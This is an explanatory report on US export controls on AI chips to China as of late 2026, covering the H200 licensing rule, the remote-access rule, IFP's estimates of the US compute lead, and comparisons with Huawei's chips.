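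The H200 came next. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell it to China, and AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. Chips still need a license, but BIS now decides case by case, instead of normally refusing, if a chip meets two limits:

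> TPP below 21,000, and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second

DRAM is the type of memory in HBM stacks and in the memory chips of ordinary computers. The limit covers DRAM inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer can't avoid it by moving memory elsewhere on the board. It doesn't cover memory built into the processor, such as the 500 megabytes on Groq's latest chip.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits |
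|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Half a B300 | about 27,000 | about 3,900 | No |
| B200 | 36,000 | 7,700 | No |

BIS evidently drew the limits just above the MI325X. The row for half a B300 approximates the B30A, a one-die Blackwell chip that the administration had refused to let NVIDIA sell to China. It exceeds the TPP limit only because of its FP4 speed. If TPP were calculated from its 8-bit speed, the chip would score about 18,000 and fall within both limits. It would still not qualify, because the rule covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

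The rule also caps the total TPP of a chip's exports to China and Macau at half the total TPP of that chip shipped to customers in the United States. Exporters must show that the sales won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau statement that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

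### The rules in December 2026

Few H200s had reached China by mid-2026. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also requires import licenses. The first deliveries under them went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's US license reportedly allows up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside mainland China.

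The US has approved the sale of far more AI chips to China than companies have delivered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) discloses requests to sell China 3.4 million NVIDIA and AMD chips, of which BIS had approved more than 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records list these as "Approved, not shipped". If all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal about 4% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 by arithmetic speed, or 6% by memory bandwidth.

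Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. BIS restricted this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million per data center or group of linked data centers. Online stores and social media companies can still run their recommendation systems without such a license.

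Because the threshold counts only TPP, the computing power that a Chinese company can rent without a license depends on the type of chip.

| Chip | Number of chips at the threshold | Total BF16 speed (petaFLOPS) | Total FP8 speed (petaFLOPS) | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 758 | 750 | 1,500 | 3,640 |
| B200 | 333 | 750 | 1,500 | 2,570 |
| B300 | 222 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,730 |
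| Rubin | 86 | 343 | 1,500 | 1,650 |

With H200s, a company gets more than twice the 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth it would get with Rubins. Either way, the threshold is low compared with the 200,000 chips of xAI's Colossus. But 758 chips of the H100 generation could still complete DeepSeek-V3's 2.66 million chip-hours of training in about 146 days.

The November rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if exporters report the shipments. BIS also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that it had never enforced. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still change the new threshold.

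### How far ahead of the H200 is the B300?

Del Sozzo and colleagues used TPP to compare the best chip China can buy with the best chip sold elsewhere. They found that the new policy would shrink the gap from 23.6x to 3.54x. These figures match the B300's lead over the H20 and the H200, respectively, if the B300 has a TPP of 56,000. That TPP corresponds to an FP4 peak of 14,000 trillion operations per second, slightly more than the 13,500 trillion of NVIDIA's server version.

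The 3.54x is correct as a ratio of TPP scores, but other measures put the B300's lead anywhere from 1.6x to 7x.

| Measure | H200 | B300 | B300 ÷ H200 | Claim that it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in the shortest format (trillions per second) | 1,979 in FP8 | 13,500 to 14,000 in FP4 | about 7x | Reading long prompts, if the B300 runs entirely in FP4 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 54,000 to 56,000 | 3.4x to 3.5x | Whether a chip exceeds a legal limit |
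| FP8 peak (trillions per second) | 1,979 | 4,500 | 2.3x | Training in 8 or 16 bits |
| Memory size (GB) | 141 | 288 | 2.0x | How many long contexts fit on a chip |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.8 | 7.8 to 8 | 1.6x to 1.7x | Writing answers |

TPP counts each FP4 operation as half an FP8 operation. IFP warns that this can mislead when two chips support different formats, because many workloads can't use the shorter format. For training, 2.3x is the safest figure. If developers train in FP4, the usable gain estimated earlier would raise that figure to about 2.9x.

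How much the approval of the H200 helped China also depends on the measure. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, previously the best chip NVIDIA could sell there, but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. The approval therefore helped China much more with training models than with generating answers.

Price also matters, because buyers can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. IFP estimates that a cluster of H200s costs around 50% more than a cluster of B300s with the same total FP8 speed. In a rough reconstruction from its published inputs, matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers, each of which rents for 55% as much.

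| Part of the cost | B300 cluster | H200 cluster of equal FP8 speed |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71 | 87 |
| Network between servers | 19 | 43 |
| Energy | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 145 |

More than half of the extra cost comes from the network, since more servers need more cables and switches. But based on the same rental prices, the H200 provides about 10% more memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300, before network costs.

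NVIDIA has advertised a far larger gap for inference, with Blackwell 30 times as fast as the H200. IFP divides this by 2 for the switch to FP4, by 3.5 for the larger groups of linked Blackwell chips, and by 2.5 for the difference in price, which leaves an advantage of 1.7x per dollar. For the second step, IFP assumes that China could link up to 256 H200s directly, a setup NVIDIA once advertised but no longer appears to sell. Without such links, industry experts told IFP, Blackwell would have an advantage of 2.5x to 5x per dollar on typical large mixture-of-experts models.

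Even that may be too low for users who want fast answers. In SemiAnalysis's tests, Blackwell racks delivered almost ten times the performance per dollar of the H100 generation at moderate response speeds, and their lead was much larger at higher speeds.

### The American lead with unlimited H200 sales

IFP also estimated how much more AI computing power the United States would gain than China from chips made in 2026. It weighted each chip by its speed relative to a B300 running in FP8. If developers use FP4, a B300 counts three times as much, while H200s and Huawei's chips count the same as before.

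| Scenario | US lead without FP4 | US lead with FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21x | 49x |
| Unlimited H200 sales, lowest Chinese demand | 4.0x | 6.7x |
| Unlimited H200 sales, highest Chinese demand | 1.3x | 2.1x |

With unlimited sales, the lead ranges from 6.7x to 1.2x in IFP's summary, though the main text gives the lower figure as 1.3x. Demand matters more than the number format. Going from the lowest to the highest demand cuts the lead to about a third, while using FP4 multiplies it by only 1.6 or 1.7. FP4 makes a larger difference without exports, presumably because IFP's export scenarios also give China some smuggled Blackwells, which would benefit from FP4 too.

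IFP wrote in December 2025 that there was no evidence that developers were using Blackwell's FP4 speed at scale. NVIDIA has since trained a 550-billion-parameter model in FP4, which makes the right-hand column more relevant. But few developers have published such training runs, and the usable gain is well below the threefold increase IFP applies.

A comparison by memory bandwidth would be less favorable to the United States. If all the American chips were B300s and all the Chinese ones H200s, a 4.0x American lead in FP8 speed would be a 2.9x lead in bandwidth, and a 1.3x American lead in FP8 speed would be a small Chinese lead in bandwidth.

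Unlimited sales have not happened. IFP expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers because Beijing had placed no restrictions on them, but Beijing's import licenses later held deliveries back. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest IFP was right about demand. IFP's estimates also cover only chips made in one year, so they don't measure the lead in all the computing power each country has installed.

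### Comparisons with Huawei

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips. By IFP's figures, the H200 has about 32% more arithmetic speed than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. Per dollar, the H200's lead is smaller, at about 16% for arithmetic speed and 32% for memory bandwidth. Both chips use 8 bits as their shortest format, so number formats don't distort the comparison.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (H200 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H200 = 1) |
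|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| H200 | 1 | 1 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The 910C does five times as much arithmetic as the H20, but the H20 has 25% more memory bandwidth. The H20 is therefore worse than the Chinese chip for training but better for writing answers.

These ratings probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters, and notes that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips. Huawei's own roadmap has no chip that matches the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

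The number of chips matters more than the speed of each one. IFP expects China to produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026, because China lacks the capacity to make enough processor dies and high-bandwidth memory. The 2024 rule on memory stacks and the controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep that capacity low. But production is growing. SemiAnalysis forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make 2.75 times as many dies for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first.

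IFP's main argument against selling H200s rests on this shortage. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, American chips add to China's total instead of replacing Huawei's. The opposing argument is that Chinese developers who can't buy NVIDIA chips will improve Huawei's software. IFP replies that the Chinese government already pushes them to do so, and that better software won't help much while Huawei can't make enough chips.

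### Arithmetic or bandwidth?

Arithmetic limits are simple, since anyone can calculate TPP from a data sheet and it covers every number format. But memory bandwidth is just as easy to look up, and the January rule requires the same laboratory to confirm both.

A better argument for limiting arithmetic is that it determines the speed of most large training runs. Matching the BF16 speed of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, which together draw 2,700 to 3,300 watts instead of 700 and need more network equipment. The export controls therefore make a training run much more expensive but don't prevent it.

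Software also helps less with a limit on arithmetic than with a limit on memory bandwidth. Better utilization can speed up a training run that reaches 40% of a chip's peak arithmetic rate by at most 2.5x, whereas 4-bit weights, larger batches and speculative decoding all reduce the need for memory bandwidth.

The case for bandwidth limits rests on inference, where the H20 kept up with much faster chips, and increasingly on reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes many answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is ordinary decode, so memory bandwidth often limits it. The adjustments need arithmetic. If writing takes up a share *g* of the time on an H100, the time on an H20 is:

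> time on H20 ÷ time on H100 = g ÷ 1.19 + (1 − g) × 6.7

| Share of H100 time spent writing answers | Time on an H20 relative to an H100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7x |
| 50% | 3.8x |
| 80% | 2.0x |
| 90% | 1.4x |
| 100% | 0.84x |

The H20's arithmetic limit makes ordinary training almost seven times slower, but it only doubles the time for a run that spends 80% of its time writing answers. This calculation favors the H20 because it assumes that memory bandwidth always limits the writing, which isn't true of large batches with short contexts. A developer could also use H20s to write the answers and other chips to adjust the weights.

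If a rule limits only one kind of performance, chipmakers can redesign a chip to keep the other, as NVIDIA did with the H20. The January 2026 rule limits both. It also requires exporters to report a chip's link speed and memory size but doesn't limit either. Both matter a great deal for AI agents with long contexts.
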